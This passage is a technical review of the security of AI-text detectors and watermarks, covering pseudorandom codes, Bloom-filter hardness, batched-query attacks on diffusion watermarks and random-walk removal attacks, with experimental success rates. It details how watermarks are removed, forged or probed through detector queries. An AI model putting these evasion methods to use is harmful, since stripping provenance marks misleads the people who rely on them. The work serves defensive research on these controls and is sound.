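The bound assumes that human writing stays the same throughout the contest. People change how they write, partly in response to AI, and each change can make the generator's imitation of human writing out of date. If the KL divergence rose by 0.02 nats between rounds, the theorem would no longer rule out an advantage of 0.1 in every round indefinitely. The defender would have to notice the change before the attacker did, since both can collect new human text.

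Text selected from a generator's output can be distinguishable from human writing even when the output as a whole is not. Suppose a generator writes essays that earn top marks about as often as those of a class of students. If a student submitted only the best tenth of the generator's essays, a detector that flagged every essay of that standard would flag all of them and a tenth of the human ones, an advantage of 0.9. It would still be a terrible way to find AI writing, because it would accuse the best students.

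Spammers have a similar problem. If one human message in 10,000 advertises a certain pill, a generator whose output matches human messages will advertise it just as rarely. To use the theorem, the spammer has to replace H with the messages of people who advertise the pill, and there may be too few of those to learn from. The defender has the same shortage of examples, so it isn't clear which side the shortage favours.

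### Rounds in real time

The theorem limits how often a defender can win against an attacker who makes the right corrections, but it doesn't guarantee the defender any wins. Even with a limit of 2,500 rounds, the defender could lose after the first. An attacker can also train private detectors and play many rounds against them before submitting anything to the real one.

If the contest lasted the maximum number of rounds, the delay could be worth having. At one retraining a week, 100 rounds would take about two years and 2,500 would take about 48 years. A university that can catch half of this year's AI essays may not mind that the method will eventually stop working. The theorem also doesn't apply to people who submit a chatbot's first draft, since they never adjust the text.

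Experiments on retraining have had mixed results. *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots* (2023) reported that an attacker with the detector's ratings and human reference texts could tune a generator until the detector could no longer learn to recognise its output, even from correctly labelled examples. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) updated an attacker and a detector together and reached 99.5% accuracy on the benchmark DetectRL after training on very few labelled texts. Two other detectors trained against attackers reached 88% and 90%. But an ordinary classifier scored 99.4% with twice as many examples, so the benchmark leaves little room to measure the benefit of training against an attacker. The benchmark's texts were also fixed, so no attacker could respond to the finished detector.

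The annual Voight-Kampff contest is closer to the game, though at one round a year it would take a century to play 100 rounds. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) reports that one group of researchers built detectors for the 2025 edition while another contributed AI texts altered to defeat them, and that the 2026 edition continues this work.

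## The view that secret keys can protect a detector from queries

Cryptographic defences rely on a secret key that an adversary cannot feasibly compute from the detector's answers, even when those answers contain enough information to determine it. If certain computational problems are as hard as they seem, a short key can protect some detectors from any feasible number of queries without retraining.

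### Why hardness does what a small secret cannot

*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) gives the general result. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a list. It always returns yes for items on the list, but to save memory it also returns yes for a small share ε of other items. A spam filter can use one to store approved senders. A spammer can test sender addresses by emailing their own account and seeing which messages arrive. The usual guarantee on ε, like that on a watermark's false positive rate, covers only addresses chosen independently of the filter's random choices.

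Naor and Yogev define a filter's resilience with a game. The attacker picks the list, makes adaptive queries, and then names an address that it hasn't queried and that isn't on the list. The filter is resilient if it accepts that address with probability at most ε. They prove that filters which save a meaningful amount of memory can resist every efficient attacker if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

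To see why the filter needs them, suppose it stores 1,000 addresses in 10,000 bits and wrongly lets through one in 1,000 other addresses. The attacker queries 70 million random addresses, then searches the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible memory states for one that would have given the same answers. A state that disagrees with the real one on more than one address in 10,000 has a probability below e⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰ of matching all the answers, so even among 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, almost certainly none that inaccurate will match. The state the attacker finds is therefore a nearly perfect copy. About nine in ten of the addresses it wrongly lets through will also get past the real filter, and the attacker can find as many of them as they like without another query.

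The answers contain all the information the attacker needs, so the only difficulty is finding a state that fits them. That means inverting the function that turns the list and the filter's random choices into answers. If one-way functions did not exist, an attacker could do this efficiently.

As a defence, the filter first scrambles every address with a pseudorandom permutation, a keyed shuffle that no efficient observer can tell from a truly random one. An attacker who chooses addresses cleverly then does hardly better than one who chooses them at random. The only extra memory is for the key, typically 128 bits. In the counting argument of Głuch and Urbanke, the attacker has unlimited computing power, so a 128-bit secret guarantees protection for at most about 128 queries. Naor and Yogev also construct a filter that withstands such an attacker, but its memory has to grow in proportion to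 the number of queries.

Naor and Yogev prove that the filter still needs a computational hardness assumption, namely that one-way functions exist, even if it randomizes its answers or changes its memory after each query. Later work such as *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) builds on their model.

A watermark detector can't use this defence unchanged, because the shuffle sends two addresses that differ by one letter to unrelated places, and a watermark has to survive small edits. The game also covers only false positives, which correspond to forgery, and leaves out removal. Protecting a watermark requires a structure that tolerates errors but looks random to anyone without the key.

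### How a pseudorandom code becomes a watermark

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it from a damaged copy. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced codes whose codewords also look like random bits to anyone without the key. The paper uses these codewords in place of the random numbers a language model needs to generate text.

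For simplicity, suppose the model writes only 0s and 1s, and at some position it should write 1 with probability p. The scheme gives each position a seed bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When p is at most ½, the model writes 0 if the seed bit is 0, and writes 1 with probability 2p if the seed bit is 1. It still writes 1 with probability p overall, but its output now tends to match the seed. With p = 0.3, the two agree 80% of the time. The rule for p above ½ is the mirror image, and in general they agree with probability

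½ + min(p, 1 − p).

To mark a response, the operator uses a fresh codeword as the seed. To detect the mark, the operator treats the text as a damaged copy of a codeword and tries to decode it with the key. The detector doesn't need the prompt or a record of past responses.

In Christ and Gunn's main construction, the key is a list of secret parity checks. Each check names a few positions, and in an undamaged codeword the bits there add up to an even number. A random string passes half the checks. If a share e of the bits are wrong, a check on t positions passes with probability

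½ + ½(1 − 2e)ᵗ.

The table gives the expected results for 10,000 checks on five positions each. For a random string, the standard deviation is 50.

| Bits that are wrong | Checks passed | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 6,638 | 33 |
| 20% | 5,389 | 7.8 |
| 30% | 5,051 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 5,002 | 0.03 |

The encoder deliberately flips a small share of the bits in every codeword, because otherwise an outsider could collect codewords and find the checks by solving linear equations. With the flips, finding the checks becomes a version of "learning parity with noise", a standard problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Five positions per check would be too few for security, because an outsider could test every possible group of five. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length. If it grew much faster,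 ordinary errors would prevent the detector from recognizing codewords.

Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, note that every known pseudorandom code has an attack that distinguishes its codewords from random strings in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. This is a smaller safety margin than most cryptography has. The hardness assumptions can also be false for some parameters. Christ and Gunn had to change the parameters of one of their assumptions after a reviewer pointed out that a published theorem showed it to be false as stated. Their other security proof, which relies only on a strong form of learning parity with noise, was unaffected.

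### What outsiders can't find

The watermark is undetectable without the key, because any efficient test that distinguished marked output from unmarked output would also distinguish codewords from random bits. Nobody without the key can therefore train a practical classifier to find the mark, however many marked texts they collect. The mark also can't reduce quality in any way that an efficient test could measure.

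A classifier can still use the model's usual patterns to recognise watermarked text as AI-written, just as well as it could without the watermark. But anyone who wants to check for the watermark has to hold the key or query someone who does.

Earlier watermarks could reuse a stored list of random seeds. Christ and Gunn point out that reusing one seed favours the same words at the same places in every response. Storing more seeds makes the responses more varied, but the detector has to compare each text with every seed. With a code, each response can use a new seed without slowing detection.

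Any watermark that is both undetectable and robust needs a pseudorandom code in some form. Alrabiah and colleagues imagine asking a watermarked model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange". The sequence must look random because the watermark is undetectable, and the detector must still recognise it after some of the words change because the watermark is robust. The model and its detector therefore form a pseudorandom code.

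### Attackers who have seen marked text

The first robustness proofs assumed edits that don't depend on the key or on earlier codewords. Ordinary users violate this assumption when they ask for several drafts and combine them. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach showed that this matters in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024). Alrabiah and colleagues recount their example of a model that marks its output unless the prompt contains marked text. This model meets the old definition of robustness because a user can't exploit the exception with a single request, but it is useless in practice because anyone can get unmarked text by including the first answer in a second request.

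Cohen and colleagues define robustness for users who query the generator repeatedly, choosing each prompt after seeing earlier responses. Their definition requires the detector to flag a text if it contains close approximations of enough blocks of the model's output, from anywhere in the conversation. They prove that an earlier undetectable watermark, by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, meets the definition. But according to Alrabiah and colleagues, the proof covers only a very low rate of errors, which shrinks as the key gets longer.

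Cohen and colleagues also show how a watermark can trace text to a particular user, even when several users combine their outputs. Tracing needs longer excerpts than detection does. All these guarantees concern queries to the generator, not the detector.

They conjectured that Christ and Gunn's code was robust to such users too, and Alrabiah and colleagues proved it for a slightly modified version. An attacker who sees codewords learns nothing about the secret checks except that they are consistent with those codewords. An enormous number of possible checks are consistent with them, so the result is the same as if the detector picked its checks at random from among these after the attacker finished editing. The proof shows that if the attacker has changed less than half the bits, by any fixed margin, noticeably more than half of all those possible checks still pass, and so enough of the detector's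 checks nearly always pass too.

This theorem covers substitutions, where one bit replaces another. Deletions are harder, because removing the first word shifts all the others, and a position-by-position comparison finds disagreements everywhere. Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by spreading each bit of the codeword over a long block of text. The bit is 1 if the block contains more 1s than 0s, and scattered deletions seldom change which is more common. This requires longer texts, and the proof assumes that they contain little repetition.

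Golowich and Moitra, also in 2024, constructed a watermark with a guarantee stated in edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. As Alrabiah and colleagues describe it, the code handles a constant rate of such edits if the attacker chooses them without regard to earlier codewords. Its symbols come from a large alphabet, not just 0 and 1, so each symbol needs more randomness in the text. Alrabiah and colleagues estimate that language has only about one bit of randomness per word.

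### Answering queries without giving anything away

Alrabiah and colleagues also give the attacker access to the decoder, with as many adaptive queries as an efficient attacker can make. Their definition of security compares two worlds. In the real world, the attacker can request codewords and submit any string to the decoder, which uses the secret key. In the ideal world, which has no key, the encoder returns a fresh random string for each request and records it. The decoder accepts a string only if it differs from a recorded one in at most a fraction δ of positions. A code has ideal security if no efficient attacker can tell the two worlds apart.

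In the ideal world, the attacker can predict every answer from the decoder by comparing the submitted string with the codewords they already have, because the chance of landing near somebody else's codeword is negligible. The answers are therefore useless to the attacker. They must be practically useless in the real world too, since otherwise the attacker could use them to tell the two worlds apart.

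Counting parity checks isn't enough to achieve this, because such a decoder accepts some strings slightly beyond the limit δ. Which ones can depend on the secret checks, so accepting them can leak the key. Alrabiah and colleagues solve this by hiding a random number inside each codeword. The encoder derives all its other random choices from that number and the key. When the decoder recovers the number from a damaged copy, it can rebuild the original codeword, count exactly how many positions differ, and reject the copy if too many do. Each codeword also contains an authentication tag, a short value that nobody can compute without the key, so an attacker can't forge a new codeword.

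The resulting code is secure for any δ below one quarter. No code that has to tell two messages apart can do better. Two 1,000-bit codewords for different messages differ in about 500 places, so an attacker who has both can make a string that differs from each in about 250. The decoder can't return both messages, so it must fail for at least one.

In an ideal code, every position counts equally, so the sensitivity attack cannot find a direction that works better than the others. Trial-and-error forgery also fails, because the decoder almost never accepts a string that is far from every codeword.

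Queries can still help an attacker a little against a watermark, because the attacker sees the text but not the codeword. Suppose a text of 1,000 bits already disagrees with its codeword in 100 places, and the detector stops flagging it at about 250 disagreements. An attacker who changes bits at random needs about 188 changes, because about one change in ten repairs an existing error. An attacker who uses the detector's answers to find the existing errors can avoid repairing them and needs about 150. Further queries can't reduce this number, because the attacker still has to create the other 150 disagreements by editing the text.

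Alrabiah and colleagues prove these results only for substitutions. That restriction suits image watermarks that hide a codeword in a list of fixed length, but the results don't cover an attacker who queries a text detector and deletes words.

### Hidden marks can still be easy to remove

The guarantee limits how many bits an attacker can flip, but viewers care how much the image changes. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) explains that for image generators such as Stable Diffusion, a small change to the image may be enough to flip many bits.

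These generators start from a long list of random numbers, called a latent, and gradually turn it into a picture. A watermark based on a pseudorandom code makes the signs of the numbers follow a codeword. The detector approximately reverses the generation process and reads the signs. The mark is undetectable, but everyone knows that it is in the signs, and a tiny adjustment can flip the sign of a number close to zero. For normally distributed numbers, flipping the 10% closest to zero requires a total change about one-fourteenth the size of random noise that flips 10%.

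In 2025, Lee, Chang and two colleagues proposed hiding the signs with a secret rotation of the latent, so that an attacker doesn't know which directions of change would flip them. They proved that an attacker who sees marked images but can't query the detector does no better than one who adds random noise.

Lee and Chang show that batched queries defeat this defence. The attacker adds different random noise to many copies of a marked latent and submits them together. Noise that lines up with the secret directions is more likely to defeat the detector, so the copies the detector misses contain a statistical trace of the rotation. For a latent of d numbers, recovering the rotation takes about d² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has d = 16,384, so the attack takes about 268 million queries.

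They tested the attack with that many queries on their own copy of the defence, which took about 23 hours on five graphics processors. The recovered directions had an average similarity to the true ones of 0.87 to 0.99, depending on how many errors the detector tolerated, compared with 0.008 for random guesses. Against a public detector that answered one query a second, the attack would take eight and a half years, but an attacker could split a batch of queries among many accounts. The operator uses the same rotation for every image, so an attacker who recovers it once can remove the mark from all of them with little extra effort.

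Their new scheme adds a fresh rotation for each image:

1. Half of the latent holds a codeword that encodes a random number chosen for this image.
2. The other half holds a pattern computed from that number and a key, and a rotation that also depends on the number scrambles it.
3. A permanent secret rotation then scrambles the whole latent.

The detector undoes the permanent rotation, decodes the random number, and uses it to check the second half. It tolerates more errors in the first half than in the second, and for d = 16,384 the theorem requires the two tolerances to differ by about 3.7 percentage points. With this gap, noise that exceeds the first half's tolerance will almost certainly exceed the second half's too. The verdict therefore depends in practice only on the second half, which is new for each image, so the detector's answers reveal almost nothing about the permanent rotation.

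Lee and Chang prove that no efficient attacker with batched queries can do noticeably better than random noise with a budget √2 times as large. The factor of √2 allows for an attacker who can tell the two halves of the space apart and puts the entire change into one of them. A change of size 10 confined to half the dimensions is as large per dimension as noise of size 14.1 spread over all of them.

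In experiments on 100 images, the attack that targets numbers close to zero did about as well as random noise. At a budget of 30, both removed a simple mark 8% of the time. For a mark carrying a 512-bit message, the attack succeeded 19% of the time and noise 17%.

### Adaptive queries and the image at hand

In the proof, the attacker makes all their queries before receiving the image whose mark they want to remove. The theorem therefore shows that queries about old images don't help with a new one. It doesn't cover an attacker who queries the detector about the same image they want to remove the mark from, as someone trying to pass off one particular picture would.

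Lee and Chang also describe how an adaptive attacker might defeat the scheme. The attacker would first learn the rotation specific to one image, then restrict further queries to changes that don't affect it. The answers would depend on the permanent rotation, which the attacker could probably approximate. The attack would still take on the order of d² queries. Lee and Chang offer no cryptographic guarantee against it, and think a secure scheme would probably have to do without a permanent rotation. The detector would then need another way to recover the random number, which they leave as an open problem.

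The two strongest guarantees cover different attackers. Alrabiah and colleagues allow fully adaptive queries but limit the number of bits the attacker can flip. Lee and Chang limit the size of the change, which is closer to what viewers notice, but allow only batched queries made in advance. Neither result protects an image from an attacker who can make adaptive queries about that same image and is limited by the size of the change.

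### What every proof takes for granted

All these results assume a limit on how much of the text an attacker can change. Replacing most of the text exceeds any of these limits, and the next section discusses the argument that an attacker can do this without ruining the text.

They also need enough entropy, meaning that the text could plausibly continue in more than one way. Suppose the model assigns 95% probability to one value of every bit. The seed and the text then agree only 55% of the time, even before anyone edits the text, and a check on five positions passes 50.0005% of the time. Distinguishing this from the 50% expected by chance, by five standard deviations, would take about 250 billion checks. A longer text can compensate for low entropy up to a point, but a recited poem or a standard legal clause may never contain enough.

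Images need a further assumption because the detector has to recover the latent from the finished picture. Lee and Chang measure the attacker's changes in the latent itself. Their theorem covers accidental errors in the recovery, but not an attacker who deliberately exploits its weaknesses. They could only test that case by experiment.

Most importantly, whoever runs the generator has to cooperate by watermarking its output. Text from an unmarked model passes the detector on the first attempt, however secure the key is.

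### Why not let everyone hold the detector?

If anyone could run the detector without weakening it, operators wouldn't have to answer queries. Despite its name, a "public-key pseudorandom code" keeps its detection key secret, and the public key only lets people create codewords. Alrabiah and colleagues note that someone who held the secret parity checks could make them fail by changing a share of the bits that shrinks towards zero as the codeword gets longer.

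Digital signatures come closer to public detection. A signer uses a secret key to create a signature that anyone can verify with a public key but nobody can forge. Christ and Gunn propose hiding a signature of the model's earlier output in the text that follows it. Anyone can then confirm that the model generated a passage word for word. They design this test to fail on edited text, so that nobody can change a passage and still attribute it to the model, and they keep a separate secret detector for edited text.

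*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an image watermark could be public, unforgeable and robust at once. Signed metadata, such as the C2PA standard for recording where a file came from, is public and unforgeable but easily lost when people share the file. Existing watermarks survive ordinary changes, but their operators have to keep the detector secret.

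Their first scheme signs a slightly coarsened version of the image and hides the signature in the lowest bit of each colour value. The image looks the same and anyone can verify the signature, but small changes to the pixels destroy it. To make the scheme robust, they instead sign an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises what the image looks like and stays similar after cropping or compression. An ordinary robust watermark hides the embedding and its signature in the image. To verify an image, anyone can extract both, check the signature, and compare the signed embedding with one newly computed from the image.

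Fairoze and colleagues prove that this scheme works if its components work. The weak component is the embedding, because a forger can reuse a genuine signature on any other picture with a matching embedding. They found that attackers can force such matches even in the best current embedding models. Better-performing models tended to resist these attacks slightly better, which gives some hope that the problem will shrink as models improve.

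Even a perfect embedding wouldn't stop deliberate removal. Fairoze and colleagues define robustness as surviving the changes images normally undergo, and explicitly exclude attackers who try to destroy the mark. With a public detector, such an attacker could test any number of altered copies without the operator seeing the queries.

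## The view that a watermark can be removed without querying its detector

The proofs for keyed watermarks limit how much of a text an attacker may change. But a student with a watermarked essay could hand in any other essay that would get the same grade, even one that makes different points. Starting from this observation, *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without the key, the detector's answers, or knowledge of which scheme the operator uses.

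### A random walk over acceptable answers

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark "strong" if no efficient attacker can remove it without making the content significantly worse. They measure quality with a score Q(x, y), between 0 and 1, for how well answer y suits prompt x. The score doesn't depend on similarity to the watermarked answer, since a propagandist who asks for a news story about an invented event, for example, may not care if the quotations change.

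The attacker has two procedures, called oracles because the proof doesn't depend on how they work:

- A quality oracle returns Q(x, y) for any answer the attacker submits.
- A perturbation oracle returns a randomly altered version of an answer. With probability at least ε_pert, the new version is at least as good as the old one.

The attack is a walk on a graph whose points are the answers at least as good as the marked one. An arrow leads from one answer to another if the perturbation oracle can turn the first into the second. The attacker starts at the marked answer and repeatedly asks the perturbation oracle to alter the current answer. If the quality oracle rates the new version at least as highly as the marked answer, the attacker moves to it, and otherwise tries again from the same point.

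After enough steps, such a walk may "mix", meaning that its position hardly depends on where it started. The distribution of its position then approaches a stationary distribution, which depends on the prompt and the two oracles but not on the watermark's key. The detector therefore flags an answer drawn from the stationary distribution with probability at most ε, its false positive rate. If the distribution of the walk's final answer is within total variation distance d of the stationary distribution, the detector flags that answer with probability at most ε + d.

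The proof has a small gap here. The quality threshold comes from the marked answer, so it could contain some information about the key. An attacker can limit the effect by grading quality on a coarse scale. With ten possible grades, that information can raise the false positive rate at most tenfold.

### Ten places with two wordings

Suppose an answer has ten places where either of two wordings would be equally good, so there are 1,024 acceptable answers. The key determines the preferred wording in each place, and the watermarked answer uses all ten. The detector flags any answer with at least nine preferred wordings. Only 11 of the 1,024 answers qualify, so the false positive rate is about 1.1%.

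At each step, the attacker picks a place at random and tosses a coin to decide which of that place's two wordings to use. After k steps, the chance that a given place is still untouched is 0.9ᵏ. Untouched places match the key, and on average half of the others match by luck, so the expected number of matches is 5 + 5 × 0.9ᵏ.

| Steps | Average number of matches | Chance that the detector flags the answer |
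|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 31% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 5.6 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.1% |

The attacker never learns which wordings the key makes more likely, and many steps restore one of those wordings by chance. The watermark still fades because only a few of the acceptable answers carry it.

In general, the number of steps needed to get within distance d of the stationary distribution is at most proportional to

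1/(1 − g) × ln(1/(π_min d)).

Here g is the fraction of the starting point's most persistent trace that survives each step, and π_min is the smallest probability the stationary distribution gives to any answer. In the example, g is 0.9 and π_min is 1/1,024, so for d = 0.01 the formula gives about 115 steps, ignoring constants.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has four conditions:

1. For every fixed answer, the detector's false positive rate over random keys is at most ε.
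2. From any answer to any prompt, the perturbation oracle preserves quality with probability at least ε_pert.
3. The graph is connected, so the walk can get from any acceptable answer to any other without passing through an unacceptable one. It is also aperiodic, meaning that the walk isn't locked into a regular cycle. Both must hold for every quality threshold from the median quality of marked answers upwards.
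4. The walk lasts at least as long as the mixing time, t. This takes a number of perturbation queries proportional to t/ε_pert.

Zhang and colleagues then guarantee a success probability of about (1 − ε)/2, which is 45% for a false positive rate of 10%. The probability is halved because the third condition doesn't cover marked answers of below-median quality. If the graph is also connected at lower thresholds, the probability approaches 1 − ε.

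The ten-place example shows why connection matters. Suppose five of the places are characters' names that recur throughout a story. An edit to one sentence changes a single mention of a name, which makes the story inconsistent, so the quality oracle rejects the edit. The names therefore never change, and all five keep matching the key. The detector flags the answer whenever at least four of the other five places match, which happens 19% of the time however long the walk lasts.

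Aperiodicity is easier to arrange. If every step had to change a wording, the number of changed places would always be even after an even number of steps, so the chance of a flag would alternate forever between about 0.2% and 2%. The coin toss prevents this cycle because it sometimes leaves the text unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues defend the third condition by pointing out that watermarks also need many acceptable answers. If a prompt has only one right answer, the attacker can't alter it, but the model can't watermark it either. However, having many acceptable answers doesn't guarantee that an attacker can move from one to another without passing through bad ones. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) ask how small edits could turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* without producing a muddled story on the way. They suspect that good answers form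 separate "islands". The problem is probably worst when the watermarked answer is excellent, because fewer answers are as good.

The theorem doesn't apply to classifiers, because a classifier's false positive rate is measured on human writing and the walk doesn't end at a random piece of human writing. If a language model makes the edits, a classifier may still flag the result as AI-written after the watermark is gone.

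### Why the proofs for keyed watermarks still hold

In the ten-place example, the operator can guarantee that the mark survives a change in any one place, but the random walk changes about five. The guarantee and the impossibility theorem are both correct, because the guarantee covers only a limited number of edits, while the theorem allows the attacker any number of edits that preserve quality.

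The same is true of watermarks built from pseudorandom codes. Their proofs cover attackers who change less than half the bits, but an unrelated answer disagrees with the codeword in about half of them. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) states its limit as the length of the passage that someone must copy for the mark to remain verifiable. Zhang and colleagues call watermarks with limits like these "weak" and don't claim to prove them impossible.

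The realistic limit on edits depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs a particular contract or speech to keep its wording can change very little, while a student who will accept any good essay can change almost everything.

Making the detector's answers useless, as the cryptographic schemes try to do, doesn't stop this attack. The attacker queries a judge of quality instead, which could be another company's model or the attacker's own reading of the text, so the detector's operator can't count the queries.

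An attacker could still use the detector to decide when to stop. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that nobody can compute the mixing time for real text, because the graph is far too large, so an attacker without access to the detector has to guess how long to continue. Although the theorem doesn't require detector access, Zhang and colleagues used the detector in their own tests on three text watermarks, scoring the intermediate texts and stopping once the score was low enough.

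They do offer some evidence that a quality oracle can make up for a weak editing model. The model that made the edits wrote poorly by itself. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text to that model's own writing in all 40 comparisons. But GPT-4 only slightly preferred the watermarked originals to versions whose edits had passed the quality oracle. This second result covers only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark.

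### Whether real walks forget their starting point

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested mixing by checking whether a walk's starting point could still be identified. They took two answers to the same prompt, altered one repeatedly, and saved about ten versions along the way. A language model then judged which answer each version came from. It judged every version twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and passed only if it was right every time.

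The researchers ran 4,555 of these tests, with walks of 100 to 1,000 steps and seven kinds of edit, ranging from single words to whole documents. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, passed 98.8% of the tests. GPT-4o passed all but four of the rest, and o3-mini, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, passed those four. A harder set of 54 tests used walks of 500 sentence-level steps and prompts so specific that the starting answers closely resembled each other. Llama passed only 76% of these, but the stronger models again passed all the rest.

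Near-perfect tracing is strong evidence against full mixing. If walks from both answers had ended within distance d of the same stationary distribution, nobody could identify the starting answer more than ½ + d of the time. So d must be at least about ½ for one of the walks, and the theorem then guarantees very little.

However, a walk can remove the watermark while keeping some of the original content. After 108 edits, GPT-4o could no longer trace one essay on space exploration to its original, but the essay still contained the original account of NASA's Artemis programme. Paraphrasing can keep such a topic indefinitely while replacing nearly all the words that carried the mark. The tracing test is therefore stricter than removal requires, at least for marks that depend on wording. A mark carried by the choice of characters or events could last longer.

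Ponde and colleagues calculate how long a walk takes in an ideal case, where every version has the same content and each of n sentences can be rephrased independently. If a share τ of proposed edits is accepted, then after k attempts the distance from the stationary distribution is at most

n e^(−τk/n).

For 30 sentences and an acceptance rate of 75%, about 320 attempts bring the distance down to 1%. Halving the acceptance rate doubles the number of attempts. Since the harder tracing tests used walks of 500 steps, their results suggest that real edits change the text much less freely than they do in this model.

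Studies of repeated paraphrasing support the same conclusion. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The models tended to alternate between two groups of similar phrasings, even when the researchers switched prompts or models between rounds. However, the researchers always kept the most probable of ten candidates, which makes repetition more likely.

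*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of randomness in word choice strongly affects how much the text varies. When a model always chose the likeliest next word, it could switch endlessly between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences over 50 rounds. Whole paragraphs then rarely repeated exactly, but individual sentences often recurred. Occasionally leaving the text unchanged would satisfy the theorem's condition on cycles, but it wouldn't help a walk that keeps returning to a small set of phrasings reach others.

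### Whether models can judge quality

Zhang and colleagues assume, without proof, that checking an answer is easier than writing one. To test this, Harel-Canada and colleagues compared watermarked answers with versions edited 1, 10 or 20 times. Several members of the team judged 795 pairs without knowing which text had been edited. They preferred the original in 441 pairs and the edited version in 13, and called the other 341 ties.

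The researchers then used automatic judges to assess whether each edit had preserved quality, counting ties as preserved. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on some of the human verdicts, reached an F1 score of 77.4% on the remaining pairs. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.) About a quarter of the edits it approved had made the text worse.

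The walk spreads over every answer the judge accepts, so a flawed judge can let it end at a bad one. If the judge wrongly accepts nine poor answers for every good one, and the walk reaches them all equally often, it ends at a poor answer 90% of the time. The attacker would still remove the watermark, but would usually lose the quality they wanted to keep.

### How often the mark came off

Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured removal directly. They marked 270 texts of roughly 650 words with three watermarks, then tried the seven kinds of edit on each, using an automatic judge to reject bad changes. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's final score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

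If the walks had mixed and the scores followed a bell curve, about 98% should have succeeded, but on average 26.1% did. Unlike the tracing test, this is direct evidence that many walks hadn't removed the watermark.

Ten volunteers then reviewed 289 of the successful results and judged 117 to be at least as good as the marked originals. After adjusting for quality, the researchers put the average success rate at 10.5%.

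That average includes several kinds of edit that almost never worked, and an attacker could choose a better one. The best kind of edit for each watermark succeeded 18%, 23% or 49% of the time after human review. These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the best edits were chosen after the results were known, from reviews of at most 20 texts each. They still show how much the attacker's success depends on the watermark.

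Access to the detector would have raised the attack's success rate. Before human review, the rate was 26.1% at the end of the walk, but 36.4% if the attacker could stop at the lowest detector score reached along the way. The gain came only from choosing when to stop, because the detector's scores didn't guide the edits.

### What stronger models change

*Sandcastles in the Storm* used models from early 2025 or before, so the effect of 2026's models on its results can only be inferred. The newer models are probably better judges, especially where quality is easy to check, as with code that must pass tests. Essays are harder to judge because readers disagree about them. General progress in judging also may not carry over to edited texts. Two of the judges that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested scored above 94 on a standard benchmark for rating answers, but had F1 scores of only 26% and 54%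 on edited texts.

Stronger models should also make better edits. The automatic judge accepted about 80% of single-word changes but only 36% of whole-document paraphrases, so attackers had to choose between small edits that mix slowly and large ones that often fail. A model that can rename a character throughout a story, or reorganise an argument without spoiling it, makes large edits more practical and may connect some of the isolated groups of acceptable texts. Faster models would also help, since each whole-document paraphrase took over three and a half minutes in these experiments.

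It's less clear that stronger models would explore a wider range of text. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had a stronger tendency toward two-step cycles than Llama 3 70B. A more capable model may concentrate its probability on fewer ways to phrase a sentence, which would slow mixing.

Zhang and colleagues expect progress to favour the attacker, and illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and the attacker adds an arbitrary numerical condition that only about one in N of them meets. A model that could satisfy both the prompt and the condition would have just one possible answer, so it could not embed a watermark. But an essay prompt might have more than 2⁵⁰⁰ good answers. Unless the model could exploit a pattern in the condition, it would need about N tries to find the right answer, and no improvement in writing ability would make that feasible.

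The scheme cannot detect text from a model without a watermark, so the random walk is useful mainly to attackers whose own models are weaker than the watermarked one.

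## How much query access adds in measurements

An attacker who can remove a watermark by rewriting the text without access to the detector may gain little from querying it. Milis and colleagues measured the gain by running similar attacks with and without access. Rephrasing without access removed a simple watermark from 70.4% of texts. The success rate rose to 81.4% when attackers also saw the detector's verdicts, and to 99.9% when they saw a score for every token. Token scores made a much bigger difference to attackers who wanted to change only a few words or to forge a watermark.

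Milis and colleagues describe their measurements as the first of this kind. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already distinguished attackers without detector access from those with a limited number of queries, but Milis and colleagues cover more levels of access.

### The comparison

Milis and colleagues had an open model answer 1,000 questions, averaging about 360 tokens per answer, and set each detector to flag one unmarked text in 1,000. To test forgery, they started from 1,000 human-written answers of about 220 tokens. Attackers either had a language model rephrase the whole text or replaced up to 10% of its words.

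The main watermark was Gumbel-max. Its key gives each candidate token a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1, and the model picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability it would normally give that token. Averaged over all keys, each token is still chosen with probability p, but the chosen tokens tend to have a high r. The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the text. Unmarked tokens score 1 on average, so an unmarked text of 360 tokens totals about 360. The detector flags a text of that length if its total is above about 422.

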